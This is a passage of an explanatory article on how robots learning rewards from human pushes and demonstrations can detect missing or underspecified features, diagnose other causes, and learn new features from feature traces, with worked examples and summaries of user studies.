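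The 2018 paper has the same formula without λ. The difference in the brackets is the effort the person seems to have wasted, judging only by the robot's features.

In an invented example, an arm has k = 7 joints, λ = 0.1, and a person pushes it with an effort of 10. If 3 units of the push changed the cup's height and 1 unit did not, then |u|² = 9 + 1 = 10 and |u*|² = 9, so β̂ = 7 / (0.2 × 1) = 35. If the push was mostly sideways, so that |u*|² = 2, then β̂ = 7 / (0.2 × 8), or about 4.4. This is close to 3.5, the minimum for a push of that effort, which β̂ reaches when the push leaves the known features unchanged.

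A drawback of the formula is that it uses the amount of wasted effort rather than its share of the total. Someone who pushes in the same direction but twice as hard has four times the effort, so |u|² is 40 and |u*|² is about 36 if the features respond in proportion. β̂ then drops from 35 to 8.75, although the direction of the push is as informative as before. People who handle the arm forcefully may therefore look harder to explain than people who nudge it.

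The robot also has to search for u* numerically, and Bobu and colleagues report that the search can fail from a bad starting point. They got reasonable results by starting from zero push. If the search settles on a larger push than necessary, the robot underestimates the wasted effort and β̂ is too high.

### Learning less from an unexplained push

The robot still has to decide how much to change its weights. Bobu and colleagues add a binary variable for whether the robot's features explain a push, and collect pushes for which they know its value. They compute β̂ for each push and fit a chi-squared distribution to the values in each group. For a new push, the robot starts from even odds and compares the densities of the two distributions at the push's β̂ to calculate the probability that its features explain the push.

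Next, the robot considers what the change in features implies in each case. An explained push should lower the cost under the person's weights. An unexplained push says nothing about the weights, so the method treats its effect on the features as random variation around the current plan. Combining the two cases gives the update

θ′ = θ − α · p · (features after the push − features before the push)

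p = A / (A + B)

A is the probability of "explained" given β̂, times exp(−θ′·ΔΦ), where ΔΦ is the change in features. B is the probability of "unexplained" given β̂, times the height of a bell curve at ΔΦ. p is the probability that the features explain the push, given the wasted effort and the change in features. Since p depends on the new weights θ′, the robot solves the equation numerically. At p = 1 the rule is the ordinary fixed-β update, and at p = 0 the weights do not change.

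In the earlier example of a robot with only a height feature, three pushes to straighten the cup lowered the height weight from 0.5 to −0.1. If p were 0.1 for each push, the weight would fall only to 0.44. The cup would still tilt, but it would not start to drift upwards.

People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues compute β̂ separately for each feature and fit separate curves. The arm then plans a new path with the updated weights. Planning is slower than the arm's control loop, so after registering a push, the robot ignores further pushes until it finishes the update. The person feels the arm change course and lets go.

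### Single pushes from twelve people

Bobu and colleagues also used the single corrections that showed unintended learning to test whether β̂ separates pushes the robot's features can explain from pushes they cannot. The 12 participants, who were not the demonstrators above, tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its angle, while the arm followed a fixed path and learned nothing. Afterwards the researchers gave the robot different subsets of the features and recomputed β̂ for the same recorded pushes. A push to straighten the cup counted as explained when the robot had the angle feature and unexplained when it did not.

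β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = .0017). The unexplained pushes had values close to zero, while the explained ones had a higher average and a much wider spread.

The averages differ reliably, but some individual pushes are still hard to classify. By a standard conversion, an F value of 9.91 on 521 degrees of freedom corresponds to only about 2% of the variance in β̂, excluding variance the analysis attributes to other factors. This may be partly due to the formula for β̂. When a push is almost perfectly efficient, the wasted effort is close to zero and β̂ becomes enormous, which spreads out the values in the explained group. Still, the overlap between the groups is a good reason to adjust the weights by a probability instead of making a yes-or-no decision after each push.

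### A user study of the adjusted update

The user study comparing the fixed-β rule with the adjusted update had 12 participants aged 18 to 30. Ten had a technical background, and none had experience with this arm. Each participant used both rules, in random order, without being told how either worked. In all four tasks, the robot started with wrong weights and carried a cup to the table. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

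People differ in how they like a cup carried, so the researchers set the goal themselves, showing participants the faulty path and then the path they should teach. In the tasks with a missing feature, participants were also asked to correct any unwanted changes along the way. After a practice round, each participant did two recorded rounds with each method.

The study used two objective measures. Regret was the difference between the feature totals of the desired path and those of the path the robot took. The length of the weight path was the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is large if they swing back and forth.

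| Measure | Overall effect of the method | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | F(1,187) = 7.8, p = .0058 | Lower with estimated β, p = .001 | No significant difference, p = .9991 |
| Length of weight path | F(1,187) = 76.43, p < .0001 | Shorter with estimated β, p = .0025 | No significant difference, p = .1584 |

As intended, estimating β helped significantly more when the feature was missing, on both measures (p = .0101 for regret and p < .0001 for the weight path). The study found no difference in the other tasks, which is encouraging, but with 12 participants it could easily have missed a small loss from discounting good corrections.

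The participants also filled in a seven-point survey with three scales. They rated the estimated-β method significantly better on unintended learning, which covered problems such as having to undo one's own corrections (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = .0046). Those degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about .02, so one of the reported figures is probably wrong, though the result is significant either way. Ratings did not differ significantly on the other two scales, which covered how well the robot completed the task (p = .348) and how well it understood what participants wanted (p = .46).

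These two results are unsurprising. In half of the tasks the robot lacked the feature it needed, and neither method could add it. Estimating β protected the weights that were already right, so people noticed that they had less to undo, but they had no reason to think the robot had learned what they were trying to teach.

The study also kept the objects and the person in the same places, and it used the same arm and features as the calibration pushes. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the calibration would transfer to another home, another robot or an unanticipated kind of missing feature.

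### What to do when confidence is low

Bobu and colleagues describe three possible responses, which *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) also lists. The robot can stop and ask for help, ignore the input and carry on, or keep learning in proportion to its confidence. Bobu and Peng consider any of them viable if the robot has identified the problem correctly; the responses differ more when it has not.

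Stopping is the only response that can lead to a new feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest it for tasks that a person and a robot do together, such as carrying an object. A false alarm causes an interruption and possibly a teaching session for a feature the robot already has. Too many false alarms could make people stop correcting the robot.

Ignoring the input suits a robot that does a routine task near a person and is occasionally pushed. The arm gives way while the person pushes and then returns to its planned path. This is harmless if someone bumped into it. But if they were moving the cup away from their face, the robot brings it back, and they have to push again. If the robot wrongly concludes that its features cannot explain the input, it also discards a correction it could have used.

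The user study tested learning in proportion. A false alarm slows learning without stopping it, and p limits the damage from a missed feature. The drawback is that nobody finds out that the robot is discounting input. It can discount every attempt to straighten the cup for months, while its owner concludes that it is badly made.

In the 2022 paper on learning features by Bobu and colleagues, the robot stops when β̂ falls below the threshold and asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person does this with feature traces, which are movements along which that feature steadily decreases. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push, which it can now interpret, to set the weight. The person should know what to teach, since they had just tried to correct it. The paper assumes that the robot can tell when its features are insufficient,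 and its experiments test how well the teaching works after that.

The responses can also be combined. The coffee robot could learn in proportion to its confidence while it moves, because a sudden question doesn't help someone who is holding a heavy arm. It could record the pushes it has low confidence in and, once there are several, ask about them after it has put the cup down. If the cup is near somebody's face or a laptop, the robot should stop earlier, since a needless pause does much less harm than a spill.

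### Setting the threshold

β has no natural scale, so there is no value that counts as low for every robot. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by running the method on a few simulated trajectories, some of which the robot's features can explain and some of which they can't. They expect similar ranges of β to work for different tasks. Their own results show that the number of demonstrations also matters. A threshold of 10 would have accepted the good laptop demonstration, with its peak at 100, and rejected all 12 together, with their peak at about 1.

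For corrections, the size of β̂ depends on λ. If λ were 1 instead of 0.1 in the example above, the two estimates would be 3.5 and about 0.44 instead of 35 and 4.4. The adjusted update does not change if the robot uses the same λ for new pushes as for the calibration pushes, because the two curves shift together. But a fixed threshold would have to change with λ.

The designer has to choose the width of the bell curve for unexplained pushes more carefully. If the curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow, its height at the observed change in features approaches zero. Then p approaches 1, and the robot learns from every push as if its features fully explained it. The designer has to find a width between these extremes at which the weights barely change for the unexplained calibration pushes and update properly for the explained ones. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this step and list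 it as a limitation.

A more basic difficulty is that calibration requires examples of people correcting something the robot has no feature for, so the designer has to think of some features and leave them out on purpose. But the features missing in somebody's home will be ones the designer did not think of, and the pushes people make to correct for them may look different from those used for calibration.

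How often unexplained pushes occur matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain low β̂ is four times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones. If half of all pushes are unexplained, a push with that β̂ has an 80% probability of being unexplained. But if only one push in 20 concerns a missing feature, the probability is about 17%, and most of the robot's questions would be unnecessary. If three pushes in a row had that β̂ and the same cause, the probability would rise to about 77%. That is somewhat too high, because one person's pushes resemble each other, but it shows why a robot should usually wait for a repeated problem before it asks.

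How long the robot should wait before asking depends on how harmful each mistake is. If an unnecessary question wastes five minutes and an undetected missing feature wastes an hour, the robot should ask as soon as the probability of a missing feature is above 5/65, or about 8%. If missing the feature could ruin a laptop, the robot should ask at an even lower probability.

### Why a longer feature list makes detection harder

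Adding features makes it less likely that one is missing, but also makes a missing one harder to notice. In the formula for β̂, u* is the smallest push that has the same effect as the actual push on every known feature. Each extra feature adds a condition, so u* can only get larger or stay the same size. As it grows, the wasted effort shrinks and β̂ rises. If an arm with seven joints has seven features that respond to the joints in independent ways, only the actual push meets all the conditions, so no effort looks wasted and the features seem to explain every push perfectly.

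In the example of the mostly sideways push, β̂ was about 4.4 with a height feature alone. If the designer adds a feature for distance from the window, which happens to respond to sideways movement, the whole push becomes necessary to produce the observed feature changes, and β̂ has no upper limit. The robot's confidence is then high, so it changes the weight on the window feature, even though the person may have been protecting a phone that the robot has no feature for. Computing β̂ for one feature at a time, as Bobu and colleagues do, avoids this combined effect but doesn't help when a single irrelevant feature matches the push by itself.

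The same happens with demonstrations. In the example with three trajectories, demonstrating the direct route with a tilted cup left less than 0.02% of the probability on β = 10. Suppose the robot gains a third feature that equals 0 on that route and 1 on the other two, and a weight vector that penalizes only this feature. With equal starting probabilities, the same demonstration now puts 50% of the probability on the new weights with β = 10, even though the new feature may have nothing to do with why the person chose that route.

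A neural network that forms its own features is an extreme case, since it can usually find some pattern that fits a single input. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem and perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The remedy they propose is more input, and more varied input. Each demonstration may fit some set of weights, but if the features are wrong, eventually no single set will fit them all. In the original example with two candidates, a detour with a tilted cup is well explained, and so is a direct route with an upright cup. If the same person shows both, over 99.9% of the probability moves to β = 0.1. (A third candidate that weighted both features equally could explain the pair, so even this alarm depends on which candidates the robot considers.)

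Bobu and Peng mention a different test for neural networks, which is to train several identical networks and check whether they disagree about a new input. Disagreement suggests that the input is unlike the training data. But networks trained on the same misleading examples may all agree on the wrong explanation, so this test has a similar weakness.

A low β̂ has other causes besides a missing feature, including clumsiness and a wrong model of how people choose. The method cannot distinguish a wrong choice model from a missing feature.

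Research from 2026 has extended the method more than it has tested it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature to find the features that demonstrations have left unclear, but it assumes that the list already contains everything relevant. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses the cause of the false reassurance, which is that moving the arm changes many features at once. The robot's motion stays the same while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable, so if the person moves only the laptop, nothing else can explain the edit.

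Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where the robot should avoid only the laptop. When they taught the feature by moving the arm, none of the four models learned that it depended on the laptop rather than on the place where both objects stood. When they moved the laptop instead, a model that used hand-built descriptions of where each object was relative to the arm learned something close to the right feature. Two models that worked out these relations themselves marked too large an area as one to avoid, and the fourth did not connect the feature with the laptop at all. They produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study. They also did not measure β̂, so their experiments do not show whether scene edits would make a robot's confidence more trustworthy. The results do suggest that a designer worried about correlated features should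 ask for a different kind of input before collecting more pushes.

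## Telling a missing feature from noise, poor learning or too little teaching

Suppose a person pushes the coffee robot's arm and the robot computes a low β̂. If she is protecting a phone that the robot has no feature for, the robot needs a new feature. If the robot learned its laptop feature while the laptop was somewhere else, it needs to correct that feature. If her hand slipped, the robot should ignore the push. If she wrongly believed that the arm was about to drop the cup, she needs to know more about the robot.

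Another fault may not lower β̂. If a person always keeps the cup upright in her demonstrations but passes the laptop at very different distances, the robot can explain the demonstrations well by giving distance from the laptop a weight near zero. That weight is right if she doesn't care about the laptop, but wrong if she does and was concentrating on the cup.

### A feature that stayed behind when its object moved

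A robot that learns a feature from examples may learn it as a function of the positions of its arm and all the objects in the scene. If a vase stood on the laptop during training and somebody later moves the laptop, the robot cannot tell whether the feature should follow the laptop or stay with the vase. A push near the laptop's new position then looks unexplained. A robot that treats every unexplained push as a sign of a missing feature would learn a second laptop feature, and perhaps a third after the next move. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that adding features this way can lead to spurious correlations, and they propose a test to prevent it.

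The robot first measures how far the laptop has moved. It then takes the path it had planned and the path the push produced, and shifts both back by that distance. The shifted paths pass the laptop's old position in the same way as the real ones passed its new position. For each feature separately, the robot looks for u*_Δ, the smallest push that would account for the difference in that feature between the two shifted paths. The confidence formula is the same as before:

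β̂_Δ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*_Δ|²))

If β̂_Δ is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the moved object. From then on, the robot calculates the feature as if the laptop and the gripper were both back in the old place, and uses the same push to update the weight. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated the test on a simulated seven-joint arm that a person could push with a cursor. The robot had one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, but had no information about which object each depended on. After the laptop moved, a person pushed the arm away from it. Both features totaled 0 on both the planned path and the bent one, so neither could explain the push. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature's total fell from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature's stayed at 0. The smallest push that explained the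 change in the laptop feature was the person's actual push, so no effort looked wasted. For the vase feature, the smallest push was no push. With the invented figures used earlier (k = 7, λ = 0.1 and an effort of 10), β̂_Δ would be 3.5 for the vase feature and would have no upper limit for the laptop feature.

This single worked case doesn't include a truly missing feature, so it doesn't show how often the test would mistake a missing feature for a moved one. That could easily happen if a phone lay next to the laptop's new position, because pushing the cup away from the phone would also move it away from the laptop. The method also assumes that each push concerns one feature and that the robot knows which object moved, although it could try each object in turn.

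Lourenço and colleagues suggest treating an unfamiliar object as a moved version of a familiar one. The robot could check whether the laptop feature, shifted to the phone, explains the push, and if so add a copy of it for the phone. This check doesn't help when no object is new or has moved. If the laptop feature is wrong above the right-hand edge because all the examples came from the left, the error would still look like a missing feature. They leave that case to future work.

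### A feature the person taught too little

Merker and colleagues deal with underspecified features, which the robot has but whose weights the demonstrations leave unclear. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, starts from a model with a separate β for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(τ))

Here βᵢ is how reliably the person attended to feature i. As with a single β, only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the predictions. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its β is 0, and the model predicts the same demonstrations whether the laptop's weight is −4 or 0. The robot therefore cannot distinguish inattention from indifference by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind, and has to find the features that might be affected and ask about them.

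It finds them by their variance. The distance to the laptop will vary less from one demonstration to the next if the person is taking care over it. In an invented example, four demonstrations have cup angles of 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees and pass the laptop at 10, 40, 25 and 60 centimetres. The variances are 0.33 and 456, so the laptop distance seems to vary over a thousand times as much. But if the robot measures in metres, the variance of the laptop distance is only 0.046, and it looks steadier than the angle. Raw variances depend on the units, and also on how much each feature can vary in the task.

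Merker and colleagues therefore work out what variance to expect for each feature. They simulate demonstrators for every possible subset of features a person might attend to, which is 16 subsets for four features. Each demonstrator produces 20 demonstrations, and the researchers repeatedly draw 10 of them and compute each feature's variance. This gives each feature two reference distributions of variance, one for people who attend to it and one for people who ignore it.

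Suppose a variance of 456 is six times as likely when people ignore the laptop as when they attend to it, while a variance of 0.33 is 50 times as likely when people attend to the angle as when they ignore it. If every subset of features is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person ignored only the laptop is 84%. The calculation assumes the variances are independent, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated.

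Irrelevant features also vary widely, because nobody attends to them, and questions about them would waste the person's time. So the robot uses a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) to classify, from a description of the task, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary, and drops those that are classified as unnecessary. The prompt tells the model to reject a feature if its importance is unclear, so the robot may never ask about an unusual personal preference.

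The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It fits one set of weights to the old and new demonstrations together, but with different values of β. The old demonstrations get a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else, and the new ones get a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else, so the old demonstrations mostly determine the tilt weight and the new ones mostly determine the laptop weight. With a single β, ten careless passes by the laptop would count against a few careful ones.

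#### Results in simulation and on a Franka arm

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, and then up to five more about whatever the robot asked. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. Asking about the flagged features worked better than asking about random ones, though for pairs of neglected features the advantage varied with the pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward was high from the start, because a demonstrator who attends to the other three features can happen to do well on height too. Asking about flagged features still worked better when the researchers added four irrelevant objects for the language model to filter out.

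Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm. All of them knew the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed how it would do the task, and in a third it named the uncertain feature. The table gives the average change in reward after the new demonstrations, where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test trajectories.

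| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its own path first | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but learns without the separate β values | −0.017 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two requests (p < .001), but the gain depended on the weighted learning. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (last row). Naming a feature may therefore help mainly by giving the robot information about what the person was attending to. Without that information, the weighting is unjustified, and people who only watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had wrong.

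The request was also ambiguous. When the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer, and others kept the arm as far away as they could. Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce the workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred having the feature named, and five preferred seeing the robot's path. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test how well it would diagnose real people's demonstrations.

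#### The feature has to be on the list

The robot cannot compute a variance for a feature it doesn't have, so it can never ask about one. A missing feature can also make it look as though the person neglected a listed one. For example, if the robot has no feature for a phone that lies in a different place each day, the person's detours around the phone make the cup pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot then asks about the laptop, but the answer doesn't help it learn to avoid the phone.

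The variance test can also miss a listed feature if the feature never changes in that setting. If every demonstration takes place at the far end of the table from the laptop, the robot's distance from it hardly varies, whether or not the person cares about that distance.

### Asking for choices instead of more demonstrations

A person who neglected the laptop in ten demonstrations may find it just as hard to attend to in the next three. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to this work, keeps the diagnosis but has the robot show two trajectories and ask which the person prefers.

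The robot classes each feature as well taught, underspecified or irrelevant, then revises the weights it learned from the demonstrations. In an invented example, it estimates weights of 0.8 for tilt, 0.1 for the laptop and 0.3 for the window, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. If tilt was well taught, the robot keeps that estimate. If the laptop was underspecified, it discards the estimate and treats all permitted values as equally likely, even though that estimate was the most precise of the three. If the window is irrelevant, it centres that weight on zero.

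The language model classifies each feature ten times, and its answers determine how firmly the robot holds the window weight there. If nine of the ten answers are "irrelevant", the robot multiplies 0.9 by the typical precision (one divided by the variance) of the well-taught weights. Tilt has a precision of 100, so the window weight gets a precision of 90, or a standard deviation of about 0.105.

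The robot then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of the uncertainty is now about the laptop, so the two trajectories tend to differ in their distance from it. The robot can also tell the person to focus on that distance.

In simulations with 20 combinations of task and neglected features, this approach beat standard preference learning by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. Telling the simulated person what to focus on helped at first, but with one neglected feature the results later declined. If someone judges only the distance to the laptop, their answers never show how to weigh that distance against the tilt of the cup.

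Merker and colleagues also tested the edited estimates and the instruction to focus on a feature with 12 people, who each answered questions under all four combinations. After ten questions, both had improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68 for the edited estimates and 71.92 for the instruction, p < .001 for each), and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The instruction also made questions easier to answer and reduced the workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but some participants disliked it because they wanted to balance all the goals themselves. Participants' rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly.

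Participants reported much less physical demand than the people who had guided the Franka arm in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7). The difference in overall workload (17.4 versus 24.2) was not significant.

The robot again received the correct diagnosis, and a simulated person gave the initial demonstrations. If the robot misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as underspecified, it throws away a correct weight. In the simulations, it then started from a worse reward and needed several answers to recover.

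### Finding what confused a neural network

Robots that turn camera images directly into actions have no list of named features, so nobody can check each feature's variance. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) instead edit the scene and see whether the robot's behaviour improves.

Suppose the robot crashes while fetching a glass mug, and a person demonstrates what it should have done. A program then changes known properties of the scene, such as an object's colour, shape or presence, and looks for the smallest number of changes that would make the robot's actions closely match the demonstration. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, the person sees that version next to the failure and decides whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the robot on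 the copies. But the person may consider the glass object a cup rather than a mug, in which case the robot should keep the distinction.

In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to pick the relevant properties without this help, and none did better than chance. Two included too many because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three included too few. For example, when told to put an object on the blue pan, they chose the target's colour but forgot that it could also have a different shape.

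The main study collected 240 responses from 20 people on 12 simulated tasks. Participants identified the property that had changed significantly more often when they saw the edited version (p < .001 in all three environments). The effect was largest in the environment with the most properties, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. When the property mattered for the task, participants correctly rejected the robot's suggestion to ignore it 79% of the time. Peng and colleagues call the comparison between-subjects, but they describe participants answering first without the edited version and then with it. If so, some of the improvement could come from answering a second time.

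The search can also suggest that something is missing. If no edit makes the robot behave correctly, the cause is probably a property that the program can't change, such as an object's location in these tasks. The search depends on a good image editor and a list of properties to try. Peng and colleagues tried every option, which they say may be impractical outside the laboratory.

### When the features are not the problem

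A person's random slips become fairly easy to recognise over time because they have no common direction, whereas pushes to protect a phone all point away from it. But people also deviate from the noisily rational model in consistent ways, and a shared habit, such as lowering the cup gradually instead of at once, can look like a missing feature.

#### Options the person did not have

The robot may also be wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

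This can cause a false alarm in the confidence test. In the earlier example with three trajectories, a person showed the direct route with a tilted cup, and the robot assigned over 99.9% probability to β = 0.1. Suppose the arm was so heavy that this was the only route she could manage. Her demonstration would contain no information about what she wanted, but the robot would react as if it lacked a feature.

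Freedman and colleagues point out that when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, the error is obvious if she does something the robot considered impossible. If she picks an option the robot assumed she had, her choice doesn't reveal the error. They measured the reward lost to such errors in simulated grid worlds by comparing the robot with one that knew the person's real options. When the robot assumed all of her options plus a better one, it lost 0.228 in reward on average. When it assumed a better option but also left out some of hers, it lost 2.059 on average. In that case her choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. A few extreme cases account for most of the 2.059 average, and the median loss was zero.

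They therefore suggest assuming too many options when in doubt. For the confidence test, this means accepting some false alarms like the one above. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the robot supplies both options.

#### Wrong beliefs about the robot

A person can also choose well given what they believe and still mislead the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example in which a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor is mistaken about which is which. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which is the unsafe one. In such a case, no reward works both under her beliefs about the robot and in reality, so a robot that searches for her "true" reward cannot succeed.

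The proposed remedy is for the robot to infer which states the person expects it to reach or avoid. A state might be a goal if every plan that is optimal under her reward and beliefs would reach it, and might be forbidden if none would. The robot looks for a plan that satisfies all of these possible expectations in the real environment, and asks her about the ones that prevent it from finding one. On grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task. A simplified version of an older method, which infers the intended reward from the stated one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method is guaranteed to violate none, but only because the researchers gave it an exact model of the person's beliefs, which a household robot would not have.

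Mechergui and Sreedharan study rewards that people write down, but the same problem could arise when people correct a robot by pushing it. Someone who believes that the gripper loosens when the arm stretches might push the cup onto a shorter path over the laptop. The robot would infer that she doesn't mind the cup passing over the laptop.

#### What recordings cannot separate

More of the same kind of behaviour would not settle several of these questions. Inattention and indifference produce the same demonstrations. Someone who couldn't guide the arm along a better path leaves the same record as someone who didn't want to. A mistaken belief about the gripper can look just like a preference for short paths. Low confidence doesn't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, a problem that Lourenço and colleagues also leave open. To separate these explanations, the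 robot has to ask a question or change the situation.

### An order for the checks

The methods fit together as a sequence that leaves the most demanding requests until last, although none of these studies tested them in combination. For the coffee robot it could go as follows:

1. After the demonstrations, compare each feature's variance with its reference distributions. If the laptop distance varies as it would for someone who ignored it, ask whether it matters, and if it does, show pairs of paths that differ in it. Do this even if β is high.
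2. After an unexplained push, wait to see whether it happens again in similar circumstances, unless waiting could ruin something. If it doesn't, treat it as a slip.
3. If an object has moved or a new one has appeared, shift the paths and recompute the confidence. If an existing feature now explains the push, move or copy that feature.
4. Otherwise, put the cup down and show the person two paths, the planned one and the one her push produced. If she prefers the planned one, the push was probably a slip or the best she could manage with a heavy arm.
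5. If she prefers the path her push produced, ask what she was trying to prevent. If she was worried about something the arm doesn't do, such as loosening its grip, show her how it behaves.
6. If her reason is real and no feature on the list covers it, ask her to teach the robot a new one.

In step 5, an open question may not be enough, since none of the five people in Peng and colleagues' pilot could pick out the relevant properties without help. The robot could show her the same path with and without the phone on the table, and ask whether she would still have pushed without it there.

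## Teaching a missing feature by moving the robot

Once a person has confirmed that a feature is missing, the robot could hold the cup in various positions, ask her to rate each one's closeness to the laptop from 0 to 1, and fit a function to her answers. Bobu and colleagues argue against this in their 2022 paper on learning features, because the robot would need a very large number of ratings and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences. Someone might rate a cup 20 centimetres to the left of the laptop 0.4 and a cup 20 centimetres to the right 0.7, and the robot would learn the difference as if it were real.

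She would find it much easier to move the arm from a closer position to a more distant one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a teaching method based on this kind of movement. The 2022 paper extends the method, which is usually called FERL.

### What a feature trace is

A feature trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the value of one feature, φ, never increases, so φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ comes before sⱼ. By default, it starts where the feature is highest and ends where it is lowest.

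To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's gripper directly above the middle of the laptop and guides it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She then does the same in other directions and from other heights. She gives no ratings and doesn't have to complete the task. Guiding by hand suits small robot arms. Bobu and colleagues suggest remote control or a simulator for larger robots.

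Unlike a good demonstration, a trace deliberately includes bad states, such as a cup above the keyboard. It also doesn't show whether the feature is good or bad. Someone who wanted the cup near the laptop could give the same traces as someone who wanted it far away, and the difference in preference would appear later in the sign of the feature's weight.

### Learning the order within a trace

The feature is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It takes the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects, or the orientation of the gripper, and outputs a single number. To train it, the robot pairs each state in a trace with every later state. A trace of 20 states gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so ten traces of that length give 1,900.

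For a pair in which s comes before s′, the network's outputs imply a probability that s has the higher value:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the noisily rational model with two options, so the method tolerates some wobble in the person's hand. The loss for the pair is −log P. If the network outputs 0.8 for the earlier state and 0.3 for the later one, P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the outputs are reversed, P is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Training reduces the sum of these losses, which raises the network's outputs for earlier states and lowers them for later ones.

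All 190 pairs follow from the 19 pairs of neighbouring states, so they contain less information than 190 independent comparisons would. The extra pairs still help when the movement is imperfect. If the gripper briefly drifts back towards the laptop, some pairs of nearby states are in the wrong order, but the pairs that compare the beginning of the trace with its end are still right.

### Making the traces agree with one another

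Ordered pairs compare states only within a trace. Suppose the network's output falls from 0.9 to 0.5 along a trace that starts just above the laptop, and from 0.5 to 0.1 along one that starts higher up. Every pair is in the right order, but the network outputs 0.5 both for a cup held high above the keyboard and for a cup at a comfortable distance. That is wrong if the person cares only about horizontal distance.

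The method therefore also pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other trace, and each end with every other end. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, or 90 equivalence pairs. The two states in such a pair should have the same value, so neither should look more likely to be the higher one. The loss for a pair is

−log P(s ≻ s′) − log P(s′ ≻ s)

which is lowest, at 1.39, when both probabilities are 0.5. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 1.45. The total loss is the sum over the ordered pairs plus λ times the sum over the equivalence pairs.

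In this example, the ordered pairs outnumber the equivalence pairs by about 21 to 1, and a mismatch between two starts adds little to the loss, so training can produce a network that gives different traces quite different start and end values. Bobu and colleagues counter this by setting λ to 10 and adding each equivalence pair to the data five times. They also tried penalising the squared difference between the two outputs, but this gave worse results.

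Even with both losses, the traces do not determine how fast the feature falls between start and end. Suppose closeness falls evenly from 1 above the laptop to 0 at 40 centimetres. Its square orders the states the same way and has the same start and end values, but at 20 centimetres it is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The shape in between depends on the network and how it is trained, so only an experiment can show whether it resembles what the person had in mind.

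### Traces that start or end partway

Some features need traces that don't run from the highest value to the lowest. Suppose the robot should avoid passing above either of two vases and, to a lesser extent, avoid the gap between them. A trace that begins in the gap starts below the maximum, and the person can indicate this with a percentage, such as 60% of the feature's range.

The robot then adjusts the outputs before comparing starts. Suppose the network outputs 0.55 for the start in the gap and 0.98 for a start above a vase, with an output range of 1. The robot adds (1 − 0.6) × 1 = 0.4 to the first output, which gives 0.95, and leaves the second unchanged. The two are now nearly equal, so the loss hardly changes the network. For a trace that ends partway, the robot subtracts the stated share of the range from the output at the end. Having to state these values brings back some of the difficulty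 of numerical ratings, but for at most two states in a trace.

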